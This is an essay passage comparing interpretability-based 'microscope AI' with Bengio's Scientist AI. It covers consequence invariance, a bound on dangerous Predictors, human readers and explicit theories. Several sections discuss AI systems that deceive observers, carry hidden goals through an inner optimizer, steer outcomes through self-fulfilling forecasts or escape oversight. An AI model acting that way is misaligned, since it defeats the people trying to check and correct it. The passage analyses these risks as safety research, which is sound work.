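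Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and led the study of addition modulo 113, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. The usual argument is that a deceptive AI could say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. In the post he calls this an "isolated demand for rigor", because interpretability also fails to meet the standard applied to tests of a model's behaviour. Superposition and the errors in today's tools would prevent very confident conclusions even if no model could disguise its processes. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he expects neither approach to achieve this for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough.

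Nanda still wants to use interpretability alongside other methods, such as reading a model's chain of thought or checking whether many copies of it answer the same question consistently. These checks are most useful if they tend to miss different things. In a July 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin summarised the more modest hope for interpretability as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. Taken literally, that would still miss about one concept in five at any given moment. By December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) was describing his team's move from trying to understand models completely to work they could test on current systems.

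Nanda's argument is about catching an AI that may be hiding something, so it counts more against Hubinger's check for optimization than against the reading that comes afterwards. In the comments on Nanda's post, one reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a network, they could run only that part. Another replied that existing explanations account for something like 20–50% of even the tiny parts they cover. A similar idea is easier to carry out with microscope AI, because people would act only on what they had understood, however little. Anything hidden in the rest of the network could do harm only if it had also distorted the part they read.

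### Consequence invariance

Scientist AI can't meet Byrnes's condition, because its Predictor has to forecast the consequences of its own answers. The scaffold uses those forecasts to decide whether an answer is too dangerous to release. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow the forecasts, but they don't allow anything in the training objective, the rule for updating the weights or the choice between saved versions to favour a Predictor because of what its answers would cause.

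Suppose a Predictor publishes a forecast that a bank will fail, and the bank's customers withdraw their money. The bank then fails, so the forecast was right, but only because people read it. If engineers kept whichever version of the Predictor had the best record after publication, they would reward forecasts that make themselves come true. Consequence invariance forbids selecting versions this way. The bank's failure may enter a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as one more event to explain.

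The 2026 paper also states the requirement mathematically. For any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for tomorrow's coin tosses, training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version identically. Training therefore can't favour a Predictor that brings about heads over one that brings about tails.

In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. The relabelling swaps left and right. If this swap leaves a Predictor unchanged, any push to the right when the marker is at −3 must be matched by an equal push to the left at +3. The Predictor therefore can't steer the marker to +5 from both positions, because that would take a push to the right at each. It could still steer the marker to 0, because the swap leaves 0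 in the same place. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper does not analyse.

A partly trained Predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry through ordinary mistakes, so Bengio and colleagues impose the symmetry only on the training process. They leave to future work exactly how the mathematical version relates to the plain rule about training signals.

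### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Removing the reward for steering people doesn't prevent training from producing a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to limit the probability of this. Their designers first specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the scaffold's safety check would multiply the odds of that harm by more than a set factor, compared with releasing no answers at all. The theorem is

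P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by grouping possible Predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss. R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C<sub>bad</sub> is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band, at any point during training.

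To use invented numbers, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If the fraction were one in 1,000 instead, the bound would be 1, which doesn't limit the probability at all.

The proof is short because the theorem assumes that a finite C<sub>bad</sub> exists. The theorem's usefulness depends on how small the two factors are. For R<sub>shell</sub>, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of them. If any given error occurs in one Predictor in 100, and the errors are independent, the fraction of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They present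 this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

In his 2025 talk, Bengio made a similar calculation for Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with a probability of about 10<sup>−200</sup>. Yet AlphaGo won, because its training rewarded winning. C<sub>bad</sub> therefore matters too, because a tiny starting fraction of dangerous Predictors gives little protection if training pushes towards them. Consequence invariance is supposed to remove any such direct push.

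The theorem identifies what has to be small but does not show that it is. Nobody has measured either factor for a real system, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R<sub>shell</sub> is not small, but finding none would not prove that it is small. The most accurate bands would be especially hard to study, because random weights almost never produce a good predictor.

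### Hidden goals inside the Predictor

The main objection to this argument is that the Predictor might develop an inner optimizer, a search process within the network that pursues a goal its designers never gave it. The Predictor could then answer most questions accurately and misjudge only those that matter to that goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous Predictor needs a coordinated pattern of errors, whether the errors come from an inner optimizer or from poor approximation, and that such patterns should be rare among Predictors with the same loss. They also expect the hidden goal to show up either in the stated explanations, where people can audit it, or as errors that training penalises. They require training to give questions about harm enough weight that such errors carry a large penalty.

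This reply is reasonable if the errors are separate accidents, but an inner optimizer would be a common cause of all of them. In the chatbot example, if one Predictor in a million had a fault that led it to approve every harmful reply, the dangerous fraction would be at least one in a million, however small 0.01<sup>10,000</sup> is. Bengio and colleagues allow for shared causes in their mathematics, and they acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common than their simplest calculation suggests if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. How often accurate networks contain such a fault is an empirical question.

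They also offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt their assumption about C<sub>bad</sub>. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, which has no goal of its own. The deployed system then becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same safety check. But this argument assumes the posterior would be safe enough in that role, and it doesn't cover a Predictor whose training stops early, as all real training does.

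The bound also applies only to harms that take many coordinated errors, so it does not protect a scientist from a single slanted answer about one protein. There, she relies on nothing in training having rewarded the slant, and on whatever she can check in the laboratory.

Much of the same reasoning applies to microscope AI. A network that learns to predict a fixed set of protein data also gets no reward for the effects of its predictions, and it has no human writing to learn human goals from. It could still develop an inner optimizer, but it would know much less about the people it might deceive.

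The two proposals differ more after training. Many people would read a Scientist AI's statements every day, and a company would normally keep the version its customers liked best. Consequence invariance forbids this, so the company would have to give up an ordinary way of improving its product. Few people would read a network's activations, and engineers can train an accurate predictor without using those readers' opinions. Internals are therefore less open to deception, provided that engineers don't train on what the readers find and the network has not already become an agent.

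## The human reader as the limit

Even an honest message is useless until a person or program acts on it. In both proposals, people do much of the slow work between the message and the action, though at different stages.

### From the machine to a decision

Both systems had learned to link the protein to a disease. The table shows the steps from this knowledge in each machine to a new treatment.

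| Step | The work | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope AI: find | Pick out a pattern in the activations that affects the network's predictions about the disease | Mostly programs |
| Microscope AI: interpret | Work out that the pattern stands for the protein | A specialist, or a second model whose answer somebody has to check |
| Microscope AI: validate | Test whether the protein affects patients, and not only the network's predictions | Biologists in a laboratory |
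| Microscope AI: apply | Look for a drug that blocks the protein | People, with programs for routine parts |
| Scientist AI: read | Read the sentence about the protein and its probability | Anyone who knows the subject; a program can use the number |
| Scientist AI: check | Follow up the evidence and test the claim | Biologists in a laboratory |
| Scientist AI: understand | Learn how the protein does its damage, so as to foresee side effects | People |
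| Scientist AI: apply | Look for a drug that blocks the protein | People, with programs for routine parts |

Someone who uses a Scientist AI can skip the third step, at some risk, and act on a statement she believes without knowing why it is true. With a microscope AI, someone must interpret the network before there is any statement to believe.

Interpretation also takes much more work as networks grow. Amodei reported 30 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. Labelling them at one minute each would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 person-years of 2,000 hours. He guesses that even a small model has a billion concepts, which would take more than 8,000 person-years to label at the same rate. A minute is only long enough to look at a few examples of a feature and guess what they have in common. Testing each of the 30 million features for an hour would take 15,000 person-years.

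Olah was prepared for people to inspect every neuron if they had to. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already trace connections in brains and cells. A biologist seeking a discovery could label far fewer features, because a program could first select those that best predict the disease being studied.

Stated theories take much less time to read than opened networks, so most of the delay comes from checking them. As an invented example, suppose a Scientist AI proposes 10,000 hypotheses about a disease. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in less than a year of work. If each takes three months to test in a laboratory, testing them all would take 2,500 person-years. Biologists can use the AI's probabilities to help them start with the hypotheses that are both likely and important. Users of microscope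 AI would have to do the same laboratory work and set their own priorities.

### Acting on a number nobody understands

For some purposes, nobody has to read the explanation. Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 actions a day on a company's computers (again with invented numbers). If reading the reasons for and against each action took ten minutes, the company would need 21 full-time reviewers. The scaffold could instead block every action that the Predictor gives more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm. If the Predictor is calibrated on these actions, the allowed ones will cause serious harm at most once every 1,000 days on average.

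The company still needs a reason to trust the number. It would take almost three years to observe a million actions, and one accident or none in that time would be little evidence of whether the Predictor was calibrated. If an agent searched for actions whose risk the Predictor underestimates, the record on ordinary actions would be a poor guide. But a few specialists can study these questions once for the Predictor as a whole, whereas understanding its answers would require a person to read each one.

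A drug company could use probabilities in a similar way, by testing the ten most promising of 100 proteins without knowing how any of them works. It could get similar help from an unread network only if it gave up on reading the network and used it as an oracle.

### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn something new from a network's internals comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself the game without any human examples and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that it uses and people do not, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. (Their preprint appeared in 2023.)

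They represented a concept as a direction **v** in the space of AlphaZero's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a **v** that met the condition

**v** · **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ **v** · **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>

at every step t, where **z**<sup>+</sup> stands for the activations in the preferred continuation and **z**<sup>−</sup> for those in a worse one. Among the directions that qualified, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which leaves most of the entries in **v** at zero. No human labels entered into this search.

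Most candidate concepts were unsuitable for teaching. Schut and colleagues tested them using an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. It had to disagree with the finished program about the best move in more than 80% of the positions that illustrated a concept, then improve on new positions after training on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter kept concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

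Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

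In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to draw a black pawn into attacking it, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, which let White give up the queen later for two lesser pieces. Without that pawn move, White would have been lost. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but few players would do it to prepare such a sacrifice.

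The grandmasters received no description of any concept. Schut and colleagues tried to describe this one afterwards, as a way of exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and defensive purposes, and admitted that their words might miss much of it. So people can sometimes learn to use a concept that nobody has managed to put into a sentence. This favours microscope AI, because a Scientist AI has to state what it knows. But the learning also depended on unusual readers, all four of whom had held a world championship title, and on AlphaZero, which could supply a strong answer to every puzzle. A doctor learning from examples would often have to wait years to find out which answers were right.

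As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the study offers only proof-of-concept evidence of learning. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The new puzzles may have been easier, and after seeing a dozen strange moves the players may simply have started looking for strange moves. The network students had learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random AlphaZero positions, but no grandmasters studied random positions for comparison. The grandmasters also saw AlphaZero's play rather than its internals, which the researchers had used to choose the positions.

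### Go players after AlphaGo

Go gives a much larger sample. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and over the next two years professionals gained access to superhuman programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. It uses KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's best move.

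The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016–2017, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, and afterwards it scored only about 0.09 lower.

Players might have memorised the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues examined moves where memory would not help. The improvement remained among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also appeared between moves 21 and 50, even though 99% of games differ from every earlier game by move 21, and in replies to opponents who had just deviated from the program's best line. The players seem to have learned something general about good play.

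Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 1.3 million moves and found that professional Go players began to play more like AI only once they could see a program's reasoning as well as its moves. Only players with access to such programs improved. The writer Henrik Karlsson notes that the change came about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, when Leela Zero, a free program whose analysis people could display on screen, was released. But he also points out that players could now practise against a superhuman opponent as much as they liked, which might explain the improvement just as well.

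The "reasoning" here consisted of candidate moves, likely continuations and estimated chances of winning. That is closer to a Scientist AI's output than to a reading of the network's weights, since a Scientist AI would offer several possibilities with a probability for each. The moves and estimates came with no general principles, so the players had to work those out themselves.

Elite chess players show a weaker effect. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analysed 11.6 million moves and found mostly steady improvement over four decades. The neural-network programs of the late 2010s had not significantly changed how well the best players chose their moves, although Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had transformed his style. Chess players had already had strong programs for about twenty years, so they may have had less left to learn.

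Even in Go, people remain far weaker than the programs they learn from. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating (the usual measure of playing strength) above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. People learn valuable things from such a program, but only a small part of what it can do.

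### Visible models and missed mistakes

Readers also have to notice when a system is wrong, and more information does not always help them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see how much each fact added to the price, and the others saw only the final prediction. All participants saw the same apartments, and nearly all the predictions were the same across groups.

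People who saw how the two-fact model worked were best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than others did, although they would have done better on average by accepting them.

The apartment used to test whether people caught the model's errors had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, even though the figure might have helped them spot the problem. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices.

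Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible figures had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those given a visible model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants got a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of a visible model essentially disappeared for them.

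The participants were laypeople working with a very simple model, and a biologist might do better in her own field. But a Scientist AI's explanations would be longer than eight numbers, and a circuit traced through a network would be longer still. The two remedies would take little effort. A doctor could write down her own estimate before reading the system's answer, and the system could mark cases unlike most of its data. Nobody has tried either remedy with a Scientist AI, so LawZero would need to measure whether its explanations help doctors catch errors, as well as whether doctors like them.

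### Competitors that do not wait

All this reading takes time, and a company whose system acts by itself avoids that delay. According to Hubinger, Olah cited Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and mostly agreed that agents would be more competitive, at least by default.

How much human readers slow the work depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose an AI needs one day to improve a piece of software, and engineers need nine more days to understand the change before they use it. A rival that skips those nine days can make ten improvements in the same time. In drug research, where cell tests might take 90 days, spending nine days on understanding would lengthen each round only from 91 days to 100. Human readers are therefore a severe handicap in software and finance, but a fairly small one in much of medicine.

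Critics add that a system that cannot act will know less. The post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that seeking out information is the best way to do science, and that a Scientist AI will always trail systems that are free to explore. It also makes the theoretical point that observation alone cannot always identify causes. If patients who take a vitamin live longer, the vitamin may be helping them, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Records alone can fit both explanations, but an experimenter can tell them apart by giving the vitamin to randomly chosen patients.

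One commenter replied that a system can learn a lot by making reasonable assumptions, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right about what causes what. The critic answered that such a system would only index human knowledge. This answer goes too far, because the data can include thousands of randomised trials, and a system can learn from a trial's results without running it. The critic's argument is stronger where nobody has done the right experiment yet.

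For those cases, people could carry out the experiments that Scientist AI proposes. Separate code that people have audited could run the routine ones, perhaps with laboratory robots, after the Predictor had estimated the risk. This would recover much of the lost speed. But a loop that chooses experiments, runs them and learns from the results is close to an agent, even if the Predictor inside it has no goals. The critic worries that the answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it. A person following the plan could stop at that step, but a program would depend on the Predictor to recognise the danger.

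Microscope AI can get around this limit in a similar way. Hubinger allows people to use what they extract from a network "in some automated way", without a human involved in every action. An engineer could read a formula once, test it and build it into a program that makes millions of decisions. The formula would stay readable, and the effort of understanding it would be spread over all those decisions. This works for knowledge that fits into a fixed rule, but somebody has to read the network again whenever the world changes enough to make the rule wrong.

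Hubinger also suggests that slowness would matter less if the tools were very good and the leading group of AI developers were far ahead of the next. That group might be able to rely on microscope AI for quite some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to make agents safe. Without such a lead, each developer would have a reason to stop relying on human readers before its rivals did.

### Automating the reader

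Another way to save time is to let an AI do the reading. In one version, which Amodei calls autointerpretability, an AI system examines the features and names them, which makes it possible for researchers to label millions of features. Computing costs then replace most of the 250 person-years of human work.

People could check a random sample of the labels. In an invented example, a person who spent five minutes on each of 1,000 labels would finish in about 83 hours. If 50 were wrong, the person could estimate that about 1.5 million of the 30 million labels are wrong, but would have identified only 50 of them. That may be enough for a biologist who plans to run laboratory tests anyway, but not for an auditor, because a label the auditor needs might be wrong.

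The sample also reveals only mistakes a person can recognise, and people will have most trouble with features that are new to science. If training has rewarded the AI reader for pleasing people, its labels also bring back the problem of deception.

Schut and colleagues used their automated reader more narrowly, to filter candidate concepts. The student network discarded nearly all of them, but it was not used to interpret the rest or to judge whether people had learned them. Its mistakes could waste the grandmasters' time or keep a good concept from them, but could not by themselves lead anyone to accept a false one.

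## Whether explicit theories stay comprehensible as they grow

A Scientist AI's theories could become too long or too strange for people to follow, even with more time and better helpers. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is unlikely. They expect the theories to be readable for much the same reasons human science is, and claim that a system built around such theories can predict at least as well as an opaque network.

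### Four properties

When people call a theory comprehensible, they may mean that it has any of these properties:

- **Readable:** a competent person can understand each statement.
- **Checkable:** a person or a program can establish whether each step is correct.
- **Surveyable:** one person can go through the whole theory and keep track of how its parts fit together.
- **Intelligible:** a person grasps the theory well enough to foresee its consequences without running the full calculation.

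In 2005, the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a similar test. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving particles can see, without calculating anything, that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure. De Regt and Dieks added that intelligibility depends on both the theory and the scientists' skills, so a theory that baffles one generation may seem natural to the next.

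Short theories can be hard to grasp in this sense. The equations of fluid motion fit on a line or two, and any physics student can read them. But for nearly 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations' solutions always stay well behaved, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

In 2009, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter for trusting its result. A weather simulation can be opaque even to a programmer who can read every line of its code, because the computer carries out far more steps than anyone could follow. Scientist AI would similarly combine a readable theory with a network that works out what follows from it.

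In 2022 the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues asked what it would take for an AI to contribute to scientific understanding. They distinguished systems that help people understand something from systems that understand it themselves. One sign that a system understands something would be that it could pass its understanding on to a human expert. A Scientist AI could state a correct theory and still be unable to do this.

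### How much length the data can justify

Bengio and colleagues give four reasons to expect comprehensible theories:

1. The prior gives more weight to shorter theories.
2. Limited computing power gives an advantage to theories that are cheap to use.
3. The theories are causal graphs, which split into small mechanisms with a few variables each.
4. Users can question any part of an explanation.

The preference for short theories matters less as data accumulates. In the 2025 paper, ten extra bits reduce a theory's prior by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, and the paper uses this number to argue that theories with hidden goals would be improbable. But the penalty for extra length is fixed, while the advantage of a better fit grows with every observation.

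Suppose one theory is k bits longer than another and fits the data better by an average of g bits per observation. (The gain in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two theories gave to what happened.) After n observations, the odds in favour of the longer theory are

2<sup>ng − k</sup> to 1.

If the longer theory has 100 extra bits and gains 0.01 bit per observation, the two theories break even after 100/0.01 = 10,000 observations. A gain of 0.01 bit is tiny. It means that where the shorter theory gave an outcome a probability of 0.500, the longer one gave it about 0.503. The odds still change very quickly around the break-even point (all numbers here are invented):

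| Observations | Total gain in fit | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 2<sup>90</sup> to 1 for the shorter theory |
| 9,000 | 90 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the shorter theory |
| 10,000 | 100 bits | Even |
| 11,000 | 110 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the longer theory |

The 100 bits might describe a rare exception. Suppose a drug has a dangerous side effect in one patient in 1,000, and every affected patient has the same unusual gene. If mentioning the gene lets a theory assign each of these outcomes 1,024 times the probability, the theory gains 10 bits on each affected patient and almost nothing on the rest, an average of about 0.01 bit per patient. Ten affected patients would be enough to justify the extra sentence. A doctor would want to know about the gene too, but a medical theory could contain a very large number of such sentences.

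At the same gain per observation, a million observations would justify up to 10,000 extra bits, which is about 1,250 characters of ordinary text, or a long paragraph. A trillion would justify ten billion bits, or about 1,250 books of a million characters each.

This does not happen if the extra statements capture nothing real. A longer theory of two-body orbits would hardly fit better than Newton's law, so its penalty would remain however many planets we observed. The prior therefore protects readers only from useless complexity, whatever the field. In a field like medicine, which has a great many true details to find, the best theory would get longer as the data grew.

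### Theories that are cheap to use

Limited computing power would lead a Scientist AI to use chemistry where quantum physics takes too much calculation. Bengio and colleagues expect it to turn to biological concepts in the same way when a biological system is too large for chemical calculations. Biological concepts predict less detail but need much less calculation. Each theory would hold only in its own domain.

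This helps readers. Human scientists introduced chemistry and biology partly because they couldn't do the calculations either, and a theory in layers is easier to learn than one that describes everything in terms of particles. People can also often make useful predictions within a single layer.

However, the relevant limit is the machine's computing power, and a computer can easily handle a formula with 10,000 terms that no person could follow. The pressure toward simple theories also weakens as computers improve, since a system with more computing power can use more detailed theories. Bengio and colleagues regard it as a strength of their design that its answers get closer to the exact posterior with more computation, but this also means that one of their reasons to expect simple theories is weakest for the most powerful systems.

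A theory that takes little computation to use need not be short, either. A program can use a long table by looking up one entry, while the short equations of quantum physics take an enormous amount of computation to apply. If computation matters more than length, a Scientist AI might select a theory that resembles Othello-GPT's many detectors more than the rulebook.

### Small parts and large wholes

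Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to favour a world model made of "a large number of simpler and specialized causal mechanisms". This should make each mechanism readable, but it may not let anyone foresee what the mechanisms do together.

A hypothetical theory of human metabolism might contain 100,000 mechanisms, each explaining one variable by three direct causes. At one minute per mechanism, a biologist could read it all in about 1,667 hours, or ten months of full-time work. Even if she agreed with every line, she would have to run the model to find out whether a drug was safe. If each variable affects three others on average, a drug that changes one variable could affect as many as 59,049 variables ten steps later (3<sup>10</sup>).

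Programmers face the same difficulty with large software and deal with it by dividing code into modules that others can use without reading them. A theory could also have modules. Chemists, for example, can use the idea of a bond without solving the equations behind it. Bengio and colleagues expect layers, which would help here, although a division that suits the machine's calculations might not suit people.

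Being able to question the system helps a doctor with a particular patient, because she can follow up one prediction without surveying all of metabolism. A researcher who wants to change the theory has a harder task, because she has to know what else depends on the part she wants to change.

### New concepts and the choice of language

A theory's length depends on the language it is written in. Switching to another language changes the length by at most the size of a dictionary that translates between the two, so the choice matters less as data accumulates. But the dictionary can be long, and while data is scarce, the choice of language could decide which theory ranks first.

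The preference for short theories also favors theories that introduce new words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory uses a concept 1,000 times and that spelling it out takes 200 bits. Spelling it out every time would take 200,000 bits, while defining it once and then using a 15-bit label would take about 15,200. The shorter version would have a far higher prior, but it would repeatedly use a word that nobody has seen before.

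Science has always introduced new words. "Entropy" was once new, and students still need time to understand it. If a new word is defined in familiar terms, a reader who gets lost can replace it with its definition. But definitions can depend on other definitions, and a reader who has to work through twenty of them to understand one sentence is no longer reading in the ordinary sense, as most people find with mathematics.

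Concepts with no short definition are a bigger problem for explicit theories. Grandmasters could partly learn some of AlphaZero's concepts from examples, but researchers struggled to describe them. Bengio and colleagues want their system to introduce abstractions and present them in a form people can interpret. If the system had a concept like AlphaZero's, it would have to approximate the concept in words, write a very long definition or leave it out.

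### The claim about accuracy

Bengio and colleagues claim that their approach can be much more interpretable than a single large network and still have "as strong or stronger predictive power". The claim about prediction matters because it is easy to make theories readable if they don't have to be accurate. They point out that scientific theories are in human language and still explain much of the data around us. In fields where the best known method is to fit a machine-learning model, they expect a causal graph of simpler mechanisms to do better in new situations, because it separates the different causes.

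Some evidence from smaller systems supports them. The dark matter formula that Cranmer and colleagues extracted from their network was much more accurate than the network on halos left out of training. But the orbit network that fitted ellipses to 100 positions predicted better than the one that computed something like Newton's force. These experiments did not involve a Scientist AI, and the 2025 paper reports no test of its own.

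The claim also covers the whole system, including the inference machine as well as the theory. Bengio and colleagues note that human theories mostly predict well when people combine them with simulators or other algorithms. The claim is more plausible if the system relies on its opaque inference machine in the same way, because the machine can supply whatever accuracy the readable theory lacks. But this also makes the claim less helpful to readers, who may understand the theory and still be unable to predict with it, just as a meteorologist can know the equations of the atmosphere without being able to tell whether it will rain on Thursday.

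The preference for short theories may not keep the system from falling back on a theory that contains the parameters of a trained predictor. A small network with a million 16-bit parameters takes 16 million bits to write down. If it fits better than the best readable theory by one bit per observation, it overtakes that theory after 16 million observations. If the gain is 0.01 bit, it takes 1.6 billion. Those numbers are large for a clinical trial but not for weather stations or DNA sequencers.

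Bengio and colleagues say that the system would prefer a compact theory to a longer one that explained the data equally well, if it could find the compact one. But its search may miss good theories, and in some fields there may be no compact theory to find. An explicit theory in those fields would be a list of numbers, and people would need the methods of microscope AI to understand it.

### A proof nobody can survey

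Mathematicians have already had to decide how to treat an argument that is too long for a person to check. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to a long list of cases and having a computer check them. People could read the program and the general argument, but nobody could go through all the computer's work.

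The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that this was not a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof and convince themselves that it was right. Here they had to trust that the computer had worked correctly, which he thought made their belief in the theorem more like belief in an experimental result.

Tymoczko was right that something had changed, although mathematicians have largely accepted the theorem. Proof assistants, programs that check every logical step, have since confirmed the argument. It can now be checked more reliably, but it is no easier to survey. Many mathematicians complained instead that a long list of cases gives little idea of why four colours are enough.

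That complaint applies in physics to the designs for gravitational-wave detectors that Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published in 2025. These detectors use lasers and mirrors to measure tiny distortions of space. An algorithm searched for better arrangements, and in simulations some of them outperformed the best designs from human experts. The blueprints are explicit, and a physicist can simulate any of them to check its sensitivity. But the researchers do not yet understand how some of the designs achieve their sensitivity. Somebody could build such a detector from the blueprint alone, but would need to understand how it works to apply the same technique to a different instrument.

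### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, the largest collection so far of machine-made arguments meant for people to read. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

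Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. The rest depend on human checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on its construction. The company also revised 14 others, Mint reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs without Lean code may contain serious errors.

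Even with a Lean proof, a person still has to check whether the code and the written paper contain the same argument. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper, so the computer had not checked the argument people were reading. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Users of a Scientist AI whose explanation did not match its computation would face much the same problem, but without Lean code to fall back on.

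The other is whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Peter Woit, a critic of the release who writes a blog at Columbia University, looked at the Lean code and argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proves only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly rules out as a solution. If he is right, the announcement was misleading even though every step of the proof is correct. A computer cannot settle that dispute, because somebody has to read the theorem and compare it with the prize problem.

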